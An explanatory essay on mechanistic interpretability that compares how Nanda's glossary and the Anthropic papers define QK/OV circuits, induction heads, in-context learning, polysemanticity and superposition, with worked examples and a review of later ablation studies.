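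Nanda is right that the error is unavoidable, but only in the head's own contribution. As he notes, a model can avoid the error by using a separate head for each pattern. The direct path from the current token to the logits, which skips every layer, could also correct it without another head, by lowering the logit for "three" whenever the current token is "four". Elhage and colleagues expect other effects to partly hide these errors in larger models, but did not test this.

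### Which matrix is the QK circuit?

W_QK compares two residual stream vectors. To compare two tokens, a researcher can put the embedding step into the formula as well. If W_E is the matrix whose 50,257 columns are the token embeddings, then

W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E

has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for "four" and "one" shows how much the embedding of "four" favours attending to the embedding of "one". The OV version is W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_U converts the residual stream into logits. Its entries show how much attending to one token raises the logit of another.

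Nanda calls the vocabulary-sized matrix the "full QK-circuit" and uses "QK-circuit" for W_QK. He notes that *A Mathematical Framework* uses the shorter name for the vocabulary-sized matrix and has no term for W_QK. The paper's text mostly supports this. Elhage and colleagues introduce the QK and OV circuits in a one-layer model as two vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrices and describe them as paths that start and end at tokens.

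The paper's usage varies more than Nanda's note suggests. In a two-layer model, "QK circuit" covers everything that maps tokens to a head's attention scores, including what the first layer's heads wrote to the residual stream, and this is too complicated to write as a single vocabulary-sized matrix. Nanda's "full QK-circuit" includes only the direct contribution of the input tokens, so for a second-layer head the paper's term is broader than either of his terms. The paper's summary, which McCormick quotes, uses "QK circuit" even more loosely to mean the computation that produces the attention pattern, without specifying a matrix.

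The paper has a symbol for the smaller matrix, W_QK, which its notation appendix lists as d_model by d_model, so it is also a little strong to say that the paper has no term for it. For the other half of the head, the paper calls W_OV an "OV matrix" at one point, though elsewhere it uses "expanded OV matrix" for the vocabulary-sized one.

In GPT-2 Small, the two candidates differ greatly in size. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the full matrix has 50,257² entries, about 2.5 billion, and would take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. W_QK has 768², or 589,824, entries and would take up about 2.4 megabytes. Both have rank at most 64 because both pass through the same 64-dimensional queries and keys, so the full matrix contains very little independent information for its size.

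A reader who confuses the full matrix with W_QK may also misread their entries. Each entry in the full matrix corresponds to a pair of tokens, so a reader can search for large values and see which tokens they involve. The entries in W_QK correspond to pairs of residual stream coordinates, and these coordinates have no special meaning.

The paper's usage fits the word "circuit" better, because a path between tokens begins and ends with something a person can recognise. Nanda's usage has the practical advantage that W_QK belongs to the head alone and means the same thing in every layer. The paper's full token-to-token matrix is less informative in later layers, where the residual stream contains much besides the original embeddings. Even in GPT-2 Small's first layer, that matrix leaves out the position vectors.

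The same difference affects "OV circuit", but Nanda warns about it only in the QK entry. He defines "OV-Circuit" as W_V W_O without mentioning that the paper's OV circuit runs from tokens to logits. *Induction heads*, an illustrated forum post, also uses "OV circuit" for the map from one residual stream vector to another.

### A formula in the wrong convention

Mathematicians usually write a vector as a column and put the matrix on its left, as in W_Q x. Programmers often store vectors as rows and put the matrix on the right, as in x W_Q. Both conventions work, but switching between them transposes every matrix and reverses the order of every product.

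Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, and Nanda writes them as rows. He mentions the difference and apologises for it in his entry on the OV circuit, which comes after the QK formula. He gives W_Q and W_K the shape d_model by d_head, which is 768 by 64, and writes the QK circuit as W_Q^T W_K. With his shapes, that is a 64-by-768 matrix times a 768-by-64 matrix, which gives a 64-by-64 matrix instead of the 768-by-768 matrix he says it is.

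His derivation starts correctly. With rows, q = x W_Q and k = x W_K, so

scores = q k^T = (x W_Q)(x W_K)^T = x (W_Q W_K^T) x^T

The matrix in the middle should be W_Q W_K^T, which is 768 by 768. Nanda gets as far as q k^T and then writes x^T (W_Q^T W_K) x, the formula that is correct for columns. The most likely explanation is that he copied that step from the paper, because he converted other formulas properly:

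| Quantity | Elhage and colleagues, with columns | Correct form with rows | What Nanda prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | W_Q x | x W_Q | x W_Q |
| QK matrix | W_Q^T W_K | W_Q W_K^T | W_Q^T W_K |
| Vocabulary-sized QK matrix | W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E | W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T | W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E |
| OV matrix | W_O W_V | W_V W_O | W_V W_O |
| Direct path from token to logits | W_U W_E | W_E W_U | W_E W_U |

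The paper's notation may have contributed. Its formula for the attention pattern, softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x), requires x to have one column per token, but the appendix lists x as n_context by d_model, with one row per token. A LessWrong post, *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, avoids this inconsistency by stating that the columns of X are the vectors at each position.

None of this misleads a reader who only wants the idea that a single matrix determines the scores. But the formula can cause a bug if someone types it into code with weights in Nanda's shapes. The multiplication runs without an error because the inner dimensions are both 768. An error appears only when the programmer tries to apply the 64-by-64 result to a residual stream vector. In a toy model with one head, where d_head equals d_model, every matrix is square and no error appears.

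Some calculations come out right even if W_Q^T W_K is confused with W_Q W_K^T. Elhage and colleagues look for copying heads using eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves. The two products have the same eigenvalues apart from extra zeros, so a test based on eigenvalues would not reveal the mistake. A test based on the norm, a measure of the matrix's size, could go wrong because the two products generally have different norms.

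Elhage and colleagues made a closely related error themselves. To compute composition scores faster, their software moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This preserves eigenvalues but not norms, which the scores depend on. The mistake affected one published diagram. The corrected version showed more composition between heads, including two induction heads that also relied on a head attending to the last several tokens.

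## What counts as an induction head?

Induction heads continue text that has already appeared in a document. Elhage and colleagues described them by their mechanism, Olsson and colleagues defined them by a pair of tests, and Nanda used his own wording in his explainer. The three accounts agree about the simplest cases in small models but can disagree about heads in large models. The boldest claim about induction heads is that they account for most "in-context learning" in large models, and that phrase also has two meanings.

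### From "Harry" to "Potter"

Suppose a text begins with "Harry Potter" and later repeats "Harry". Each name is a single token, with "Harry" at positions 1 and 9 and "Potter" at position 2. The model has to predict the token at position 10.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Potter" attends to the position before it. It copies information about "Harry" into the residual stream at "Potter", which now records both that this token is "Potter" and that the token before it was "Harry".
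2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Harry", in effect a search for any position whose previous token was "Harry". The key at "Potter" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it has found and writes it to position 9, which raises the logit of "Potter".

The search in step 2 doesn't depend on the token at position 2 being "Potter". The key is computed from what the previous-token head wrote, and the value from the token itself, so the same pair of heads can work for any two tokens, even two that never normally occur together. Nanda's example is "James", which many surnames can follow. A model can use memorised statistics to predict "Bond", "Cameron" or "Brown" as likely surnames, but it has to search the text to determine which of them has appeared in this document.

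The algebra of the attention score shows what the earlier head contributes. Let h and p be the embeddings of "Harry" and "Potter", let W_QK belong to the induction head, and let M be the W_OV matrix of the previous-token head. If we ignore position vectors and LayerNorm, and assume that the previous-token head attends only to the previous token, the residual stream at "Potter" is p + Mh. The score from the second "Harry" to "Potter" is then

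h^T W_QK (p + Mh) = h^T W_QK p + h^T W_QK M h

The first term depends on the particular pair "Harry" and "Potter". The second compares the current "Harry" with the earlier one, and it produces induction if it is large whenever the two tokens are the same. Without the earlier head, the stream at "Potter" would hold only that token and its position, so there would be no second term. A standard one-layer transformer therefore has no induction heads. Interpretability researchers use the term K-composition when a later head's key depends on an earlier head's output.

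Copying earlier text can also make a prediction worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that a model became worse at predicting that first "Potter" when induction heads formed during training, because it predicted another "Dursley" instead.

### Behaviour, head and circuit

Nanda gives three entries where many writers use one phrase. The induction behaviour is the task of spotting and continuing a repeated sequence, however the model does it. An induction head is the single head that attends to "Potter" and predicts it. An induction circuit is the induction head together with the previous-token head, which is not itself an induction head.

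Olsson and colleagues use the term more loosely than Nanda. In their introduction they call the induction head "a circuit whose function is to look back over the sequence", but a few pages later they define it as one head with two properties. Nanda's separation of the head from the circuit is an improvement, because the tests identify a head and not the circuit behind it.

He does not keep to it perfectly. He defines an induction circuit as one that uses K-composition, then describes "pointer arithmetic" as another way to create an induction circuit, although it uses a different kind of composition. The name comes from programming, where a pointer is a variable that stores the location of another variable. On the Harry Potter example it works like this:

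1. A duplicate-token head at the second "Harry" attends to the first "Harry" and copies its position, 1.
2. The later head's query turns "position 1" into "position 2" and attends there.
3. The later head copies "Potter" and raises its logit, as before.

Here the earlier head changes the query instead of the key, which is called Q-composition. Adding one to a position sounds like a job for a non-linear layer, but a matrix can do it if the model encodes position n as the pair (sin ωn, cos ωn) for some fixed ω. The standard formulas for adding angles give

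sin ω(n + 1) = cos ω · sin ωn + sin ω · cos ωn

cos ω(n + 1) = cos ω · cos ωn − sin ω · sin ωn

The factors cos ω and sin ω are constants, so moving one position along rotates the pair by a fixed angle, and W_QK can include that rotation. Olsson and colleagues had already called this mechanism "pointer-arithmetic" and reported evidence of it in GPT-2. Their own models could not use it because those models did not add positional embeddings to the residual stream. Nanda notes that GPT-2 and similar models form induction heads less easily. He guesses that having two possible mechanisms weakens the training signal for each.

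### Two scores on random tokens

On their repeated random tokens, Olsson and colleagues test each head for two properties, prefix matching and copying.

The prefix matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token that came next last time. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it as follows for a sequence of s random tokens followed by a repeat of its first s − 1 tokens:

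score = (A_{s+1, 2} + A_{s+2, 3} + … + A_{2s−1, s}) / (s − 1)

A_{i, j} is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the sequence "lamp seven of green lamp seven of", where s is 4, the second "lamp" should attend to the first "seven", the second "seven" to the first "of", and the second "of" to "green". If the head's weights for these pairs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is their average, 0.8.

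The copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with other logits. A head needs both prefix matching and copying to qualify, though Olsson and colleagues note that real heads fall along a continuum. One head they present as an induction head scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. It attends to matching words across English, French and German, and the researchers suspect that later layers process its output further.

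Nanda's definition has the same two criteria. An induction head attends to the token just after an earlier copy of the current token, and it predicts that this token will come next. He ties the first criterion to the QK circuit and the second to the OV circuit, and explains that "predicts" typically means raising the token's logit directly. Unlike Olsson and colleagues' definition, his does not mention random tokens, so it leaves open what text to test the head on.

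Nanda words one detail better than Olsson and colleagues, who define prefix matching as attention to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". Read literally, this means the second "Harry" attends to whatever came before the first "Harry". Their next sentence gives the right target, the token that induction would suggest comes next. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* also makes a small error, describing prefix matching as attention to the first A in the pattern "A B … A", which would fit a duplicate-token head. In both the formula above and Nanda's sentence, the head correctly attends to B.

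### Heads that pass one definition and fail another

Because the definitions test different things, it is easy to construct heads that meet one but not another. Many later studies select heads by prefix matching alone, so the table includes that as a definition too.

| Hypothetical head | Two-head mechanism, 2021 | Both scores, 2022 | The explainer | Prefix matching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a previous-token head and raises "Potter" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
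| Uses pointer arithmetic and raises "Potter" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attends to "Potter" and lowers its logit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Attends to "Potter" but only passes information to later heads | No | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Does induction on ordinary text but not on random tokens | Depends on its wiring | No | Yes | No |

Nanda calls a head that attends to "Potter" and lowers its logit an anti-induction head. Olsson and colleagues found a few in their models of more than 16 layers and called them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads. In 2022 Nanda wrote that nobody was sure why they existed. *Copy Suppression* (2023), which he co-wrote, offers a possible explanation. It describes two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of a token the model is already predicting.

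On repeated random tokens, a head that suppresses whatever the model already expects could look just like an anti-induction head. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and "Harry" appears again, an ordinary induction head makes "Potter" likely, and the suppressing head would then attend to the earlier "Potter" and make it less likely. It would attend there because the model expected "Potter", and might not use the fact that "Potter" followed "Harry". In that case it would meet the attention half of the definition, but that half would give the wrong idea of how it works.

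A head that works only on ordinary text is harder to find because the standard test cannot detect it. A reader of the forum post asked whether such heads exist, and the post's author did not know. He reported related evidence from GPT-2 Small, where some heads depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores. Nobody had worked out what those heads were doing.

A head can also pass every test and still do something else in ordinary text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Redwood's study of the John and Mary sentences, describes two heads that score well on both prefix matching and copying. At the second "John", they attend to the "and" that followed the first "John", as an induction head should. But "and" would be a poor next word, and later heads use the output of these two heads as a sign that "John" is a repeated name. The forum post adds that two of the heads that copy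 "Mary" as the final answer are in the top 10% on both scores.

### What causal scrubbing showed

*Some common confusion about induction heads* says that people often combine the two definitions without noticing. They introduce induction heads with the two-head mechanism from a toy model, then say the heads matter because they explain in-context learning in large models. But the heads in large models are those that pass the behavioural tests, and no one has shown that they use the two-head mechanism. The post mentions many people who wrongly believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism in large models.

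The simple two-head account of induction is incomplete even in a two-layer toy model without MLPs. Redwood tested it there with causal scrubbing, which replaces the parts of a computation that an explanation treats as irrelevant. *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of reading notes, reports that the account recovered 35% of the performance the researchers were trying to explain. They recovered 86% after allowing the heads to use more information, including matches on three consecutive tokens instead of one.

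Longer matches are useful because a single repeated word is weak evidence that a whole phrase is about to repeat. If the text so far contains "said Harry quietly" and "Harry Potter", and now ends in "said Harry", then matching both words favors "quietly" over "Potter" more clearly than matching "Harry" alone. The two-head circuit cannot match both words, because its previous-token head carries information about only one token.

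It is less clear what the 35% score means for the original account. The forum post's author calls the two-head mechanism probably the best short description of these heads, but could not decide whether it was mostly right with some details missing or only a small part of what happens. A low score shows that a model restricted to the mechanism loses much of the benefit, not that the mechanism is absent.

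### Two senses of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. They measure it with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Their in-context learning score compares the average loss at the 500th token with that at the 50th. In most of their models, the loss ended up about 0.4 lower at the 500th token. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability there as at the 50th.

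Many other papers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt contains worked examples of a task. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that this sense gets more attention, but say they chose a broader one because it isn't limited to a particular set of tasks. Nanda follows them, calls few-shot learning one instance of the general phenomenon, and warns that other works may use the term differently.

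The two measures can respond very differently to model size. Olsson and colleagues were surprised to find roughly the same score in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Few-shot learning improves greatly with size, so their score must leave out much of what people value in it. A claim about one sense therefore needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to the other.

### The evidence from 2022

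Olsson and colleagues presented their main claim as a hypothesis that induction heads "might" be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. Their best evidence comes from models of one to six layers.

In one experiment they changed the architecture so that a head's key could mix in the key from the previous position:

new k_j = a k_j + (1 − a) k_{j−1}

A transformer can be modified to mix each token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion between 0 and 1 that it learns during training. In "Harry Potter", the key for "Potter" then contains information about "Harry", so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. Ordinary one-layer models predict the 500th token hardly better than the 50th, but one-layer models with mixed keys did improve between those points. Two-layer models with mixed keys showed this improvement earlier in training than ordinary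 two-layer models.

The researchers also ablated heads, meaning they ran the trained model without them. In small models with no MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers treated the ablation evidence as only suggestive for small models with MLPs, because an MLP and a head can contribute jointly and an ablation doesn't show how much each contributed.

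"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no full set of ablations for its large models, which have up to 13 billion parameters, and relies instead on timing. Induction heads appeared early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and over 75% of the final in-context learning appeared in the same period. The timing is rough because the paper uses only about 15 snapshots of each large model. The paper also suggests another explanation, that models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and that induction heads are just one result.

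"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives a few examples of heads in large models that do more than copy. One head was tested on made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, even when the words were different. The examples make it plausible that these heads help with few-shot tasks, but a few chosen heads cannot show how much such heads contribute overall.

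Nanda is less careful about this distinction. He writes in his entry on in-context learning that induction heads "seem" to drive it, but in the section on induction circuits that they "are crucial to in-context learning". The stronger claim is fair for small models and the 50th-to-500th-token measure. For large models, he had only the correlations above, from a paper he co-wrote. A reader who takes in-context learning to mean few-shot learning would also read the sentence as a claim that nobody had tested.

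### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the few-shot sense in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They selected heads by prefix matching, using 50 random tokens repeated four times, and did not measure copying. They argue that a high prefix matching score is enough to identify an induction head, though they call the score a proxy and say that confirming a true induction head requires mechanistic verification.

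They removed the top 1% or 3% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over other text. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so 1% is about ten. About 3% of its heads scored 0.3 or more, so the larger group included some that put only about a third of their attention on the right tokens. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

One task was to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they did not. With ten examples in the prompt and a chance level of 50%, the models scored:

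| Heads removed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% by prefix matching | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |

The drop of "up to ~32%" in Crosbie and Shutova's abstract is in percentage points. Llama's score fell from 91.3% to 59.7% when they removed 1% of heads, and by nearly 40 points when they removed 3%. In another test, they kept the heads but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Llama scored 65.3% with the top 1% of heads blocked this way, so most of the drop from removing them came from losing that attention pattern.

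These results are strong evidence that some heads with high prefix matching scores matter for few-shot learning, but weaker evidence that they matter because of induction, since the same heads may also perform other functions.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) investigated that possibility in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as "give the capital". To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

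The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But a typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, so ablating a large group of "induction heads" is likely to remove some function-vector heads as well.

At first, Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the ablation but left the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

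On the loss measure, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt therefore propose calling this measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot tasks. On this evidence, Olsson and colleagues were right that induction heads affect the quantity they measured, but the result does not carry over to few-shot learning in larger models.

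It is less clear whether Yin and Steinhardt have explained away the drops that Crosbie and Shutova found, because they used different tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's letter task, the correct label always appears among the examples, so a head that copies labels can help directly. Yin and Steinhardt asked for answers that were not in the prompt. The blocking experiment does not settle the question either, since a function-vector head may also need to read the labels that the block hid. A fair test would repeat the letter task with the function-vector heads protected.

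### Training a model with less reason to copy

Models might need induction heads to develop function-vector heads, even if they rely on function-vector heads once trained. In seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, and no head changed in the opposite direction. The researchers conjectured that induction helps models develop function-vector heads, and suggested testing this by suppressing induction during training.

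Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair already seen earlier in the text. In "Harry Potter … Harry Potter", for example, they ignored errors on the second "Potter", which the model could have predicted from the earlier pair. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal. By step 5,000, an ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the new model only 13.3%. A control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random reached 93.5%, so the difference was due to which tokens the researchers left out.

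They then gave the models 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, like the one about capitals. At the end of training, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the new one 19.5%. In some tasks the right answer appeared among the examples, and when the researchers excluded those cases, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% while the new one scored 22.1%. Both models began to learn the tasks at about the same time, but the token-loss difference got worse in the new model as training went on.

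This is good evidence against the idea that induction heads must appear suddenly before a model can learn such tasks. It does not rule out that induction heads contribute, because the accuracies are low, the main comparison rests on one training run of each model, and the new model still had some prefix matching. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

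The remaining heads also show what can go wrong when researchers skip the copying score. Six of the new model's ten best heads by prefix matching lowered the logit of the token that an induction head should raise, as did two of the ordinary model's top ten. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) selects heads for ablation by a copy score rather than by prefix matching, so two studies that both report removing "induction heads" may have removed different heads.

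## How do polysemanticity and superposition differ?

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some neurons have to help represent more than one. But a researcher can establish that a neuron is polysemantic without knowing why, and the cause may not be superposition.

The explainer and the two papers behind these terms word them as follows:

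| Source | Polysemantic neurons | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | neurons that "respond to multiple unrelated inputs" | "a circuit spreads a feature across many neurons" |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | neurons "responding to several unrelated features" | "more features than dimensions" |
| Nanda, 2022 | "a single neuron activation corresponds to multiple features" | "more than n features in an n dimensional activation space" |

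Nanda leaves the word "unrelated" out of his definition of polysemanticity, although his example is a neuron that fires on pictures of dice and pictures of poets. Olah and colleagues describe neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to dog heads facing either left or right. If left-facing and right-facing heads are two features, these neurons are polysemantic under the first line of Nanda's definition. Olah and colleagues call them "multifaceted" instead. Both they and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserve "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to unrelated features.

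Neurons that are hard to describe are very common. In *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a larger GPT-2 model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%. The rest aren't necessarily polysemantic, since a neuron may also be hard to explain because its activity has no recognisable pattern.

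### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons, which can take negative values, and the network represents two features along the diagonals:

A = (0.71, 0.71)

B = (0.71, −0.71)

Both directions have length 1. The reading for a feature is the dot product of the neurons' values with that feature's direction.

| Features on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B |
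|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron responds to both A and B, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the readings are right in every row because the two features' directions are at right angles. There is no superposition, since two features fit into two dimensions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

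Nanda notes in a bullet labelled "Subtlety" that superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity, but not the other way round. Elhage and colleagues describe an extreme case of polysemanticity without superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where every neuron helps to represent every input but the network has no more features than dimensions.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of neurons in language models, has an example that separates the 2020 wording from the 2022 wording. A model has 100 neurons, and each represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This is superposition by the 2022 wording, because there are 200 features in 100 dimensions, but not by the 2020 wording, because no feature is spread over several neurons. In the diagonal example, each feature is spread over both neurons, but there is no superposition by the 2022 count.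 Olah and colleagues added that the spreading was "presumably" a way to pack in more features, so they might not have applied their term to the diagonals either.

Nanda says that superposition implies polysemanticity, but this strictly holds only because he doesn't require a polysemantic neuron's features to be unrelated. If a layer has more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to two features, but those features may be related. He also calls polysemanticity "equivalent" to the neurons not being interpretable, which is a little too strong, since a neuron with no discernible pattern is uninterpretable without being polysemantic.

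### Three features in two dimensions

Now let a network represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

w_1 = (1, 0)

w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5, so the reading for one feature also includes part of the others. Researchers call this interference. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, can remove some of it.

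| Features on | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is on, the ReLU removes all the interference. When features 1 and 2 are both on, it removes the false reading of −1 for feature 3 but cannot restore the missing half of each active feature. When all three are on, their vectors cancel and the information is lost.

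The alternative is to put features 1 and 2 at right angles, drop feature 3, and always guess its average value. Suppose each feature is on independently with probability p and has the value 1 when it is on. The expected squared errors are

three features at 120 degrees: 3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3

dropping feature 3: p(1 − p)

The first term covers the cases with two features on, which give two errors of 0.5, and the second covers the case with all three on, which gives three errors of 1. If each feature is on half the time, superposition gives an error of 0.56 and dropping a feature gives 0.25. If each is on 1% of the time, the errors are about 0.00015 and 0.0099, so superposition is far better. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, where the better arrangement changes abruptly.

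A set of more than n directions in n dimensions is often called an "overcomplete basis", but as Nanda notes, it is not a basis. A basis gives every vector exactly one description. For the three directions here, w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0, so the vector (1, 0) can be written as either w_1 or 2w_1 + w_2 + w_3. To work out which features produced (1, 0), a researcher needs a further assumption, usually that few features are on at once, which favours w_1 alone.

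### What the toy models learned

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues left the choice of arrangement to training. They generated artificial inputs x with n features. Each feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed x into m numbers and tried to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and a negative bias in b can cancel small amounts of interference. Training minimised

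loss = sum over i of I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. Sparsity determines how often features interfere, and importance determines how much an error costs.

With five features and two dimensions, a model trained on dense data represented the two most important features in a dimension each and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions. At 90%, all five features formed a pentagon. In models with 20 features and five dimensions, superposition affected the less important features first, and the most important ones only as sparsity increased further.

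The ReLU is essential to superposition in these models. An otherwise identical model without it always kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is on, which is why the models tended to learn arrangements like antipodal pairs. In Nanda's example, each feature in a pair is on 1% of the time, so the pair is useful about 2% of the time and fails about 0.01% of the time, when both are on.

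Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = |W_i|² / (sum over j of (Ŵ_i · W_j)²)

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. Each of the three features above has a D of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, so their D values add up to 2, the number of dimensions. When the researchers trained a model on 400 equally important features, many of the D values clustered at simple fractions such as 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to triangles, antipodal pairs and pentagons.

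In "Toy Models of Superposition", a linear representation exhibits superposition if W^T W is not invertible. This test works only if W includes just the features that the network represents. In the dense five-feature model, the three ignored features have columns of zeros, so W^T W is not invertible even though nothing is in superposition.

Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the experiment, so there is little doubt about the toy results. Redwood's study of a slightly different model, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), found that many features were either ignored or given a full dimension, depending on their importance. It is less clear whether the results apply to real networks. Nanda's answer to whether the geometry generalises is "Extremely unclear!", and Elhage and colleagues suspected that it was partly peculiar to their model. Their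 best argument for the toy models' relevance was that the predictions fitted what researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons, but other causes might also explain those observations.

### Privileged bases and the residual stream

The toy model in that experiment has superposition but no polysemantic neurons, because strictly speaking it has no neurons. Its hidden vector h can rotate freely, like the residual stream. The neurons of an MLP layer, by contrast, form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture makes special.

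Feature B from the diagonal example shows why a privileged basis favors aligning features with neurons. A ReLU turns (0.71, −0.71) into (0.71, 0), which gives readings of 0.5 for both A and B. If B lay along the axis of neuron 1 instead, it would be (1, 0) and would pass through the ReLU unchanged. This favors alignment but doesn't guarantee it, and superposition pushes the other way.

Nanda agrees with the paper here and adds a useful distinction between a privileged basis and an interpretable one, in which each direction corresponds to a feature. Researchers might find an interpretable basis by analysing a trained network, but it is privileged only if they could have predicted it from the architecture. He states this clumsily, writing first that a privileged basis need not be interpretable and then that it "needs to be interpretable a priori". The second phrase seems to mean only that the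 architecture gives researchers a reason to examine that basis.

Nanda avoids calling the residual stream polysemantic because, in his words, "there's no privileged basis to be polysemantic in". In GPT-2 Small, the stream's 768 coordinates are arbitrary, so one would expect each to respond to a mixture of features even if the stream held only ten. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses the phrase "polysemanticity of residual stream basis elements", but calls this unsurprising for the same reason. The disagreement is only about the word, but the looser usage could lead readers to mistake mixed coordinates for evidence of superposition.

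Nanda thinks of privilege as a matter of degree, because computer arithmetic and Adam, a common training algorithm, slightly favour the standard axes in every layer.

### Bottleneck and neuron superposition

Nanda named two kinds of superposition, which differ in whether the space has neurons. Bottleneck superposition occurs in spaces such as the residual stream, queries and keys, which pass information between linear maps. He associates it with storage. Neuron superposition occurs when an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons. He associates it with computation, because the layer processes more features than it has non-linear functions.

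He finds bottleneck superposition unsurprising. With about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, he writes, there "almost has to be" superposition. He is right if each token's identity counts as a feature. But a network could instead describe tokens by their properties, and 16 yes-or-no properties are enough to distinguish 65,536 tokens.

Elhage and colleagues don't use Nanda's two terms, but they study both cases. The main toy model is an example of bottleneck superposition. For computation, they trained a network to output the absolute value of each input, using

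|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can do this for 20 features. When the researchers trained a network with 40 neurons on 100 sufficiently sparse features, it represented more features than it had neurons and still approximated the absolute values.

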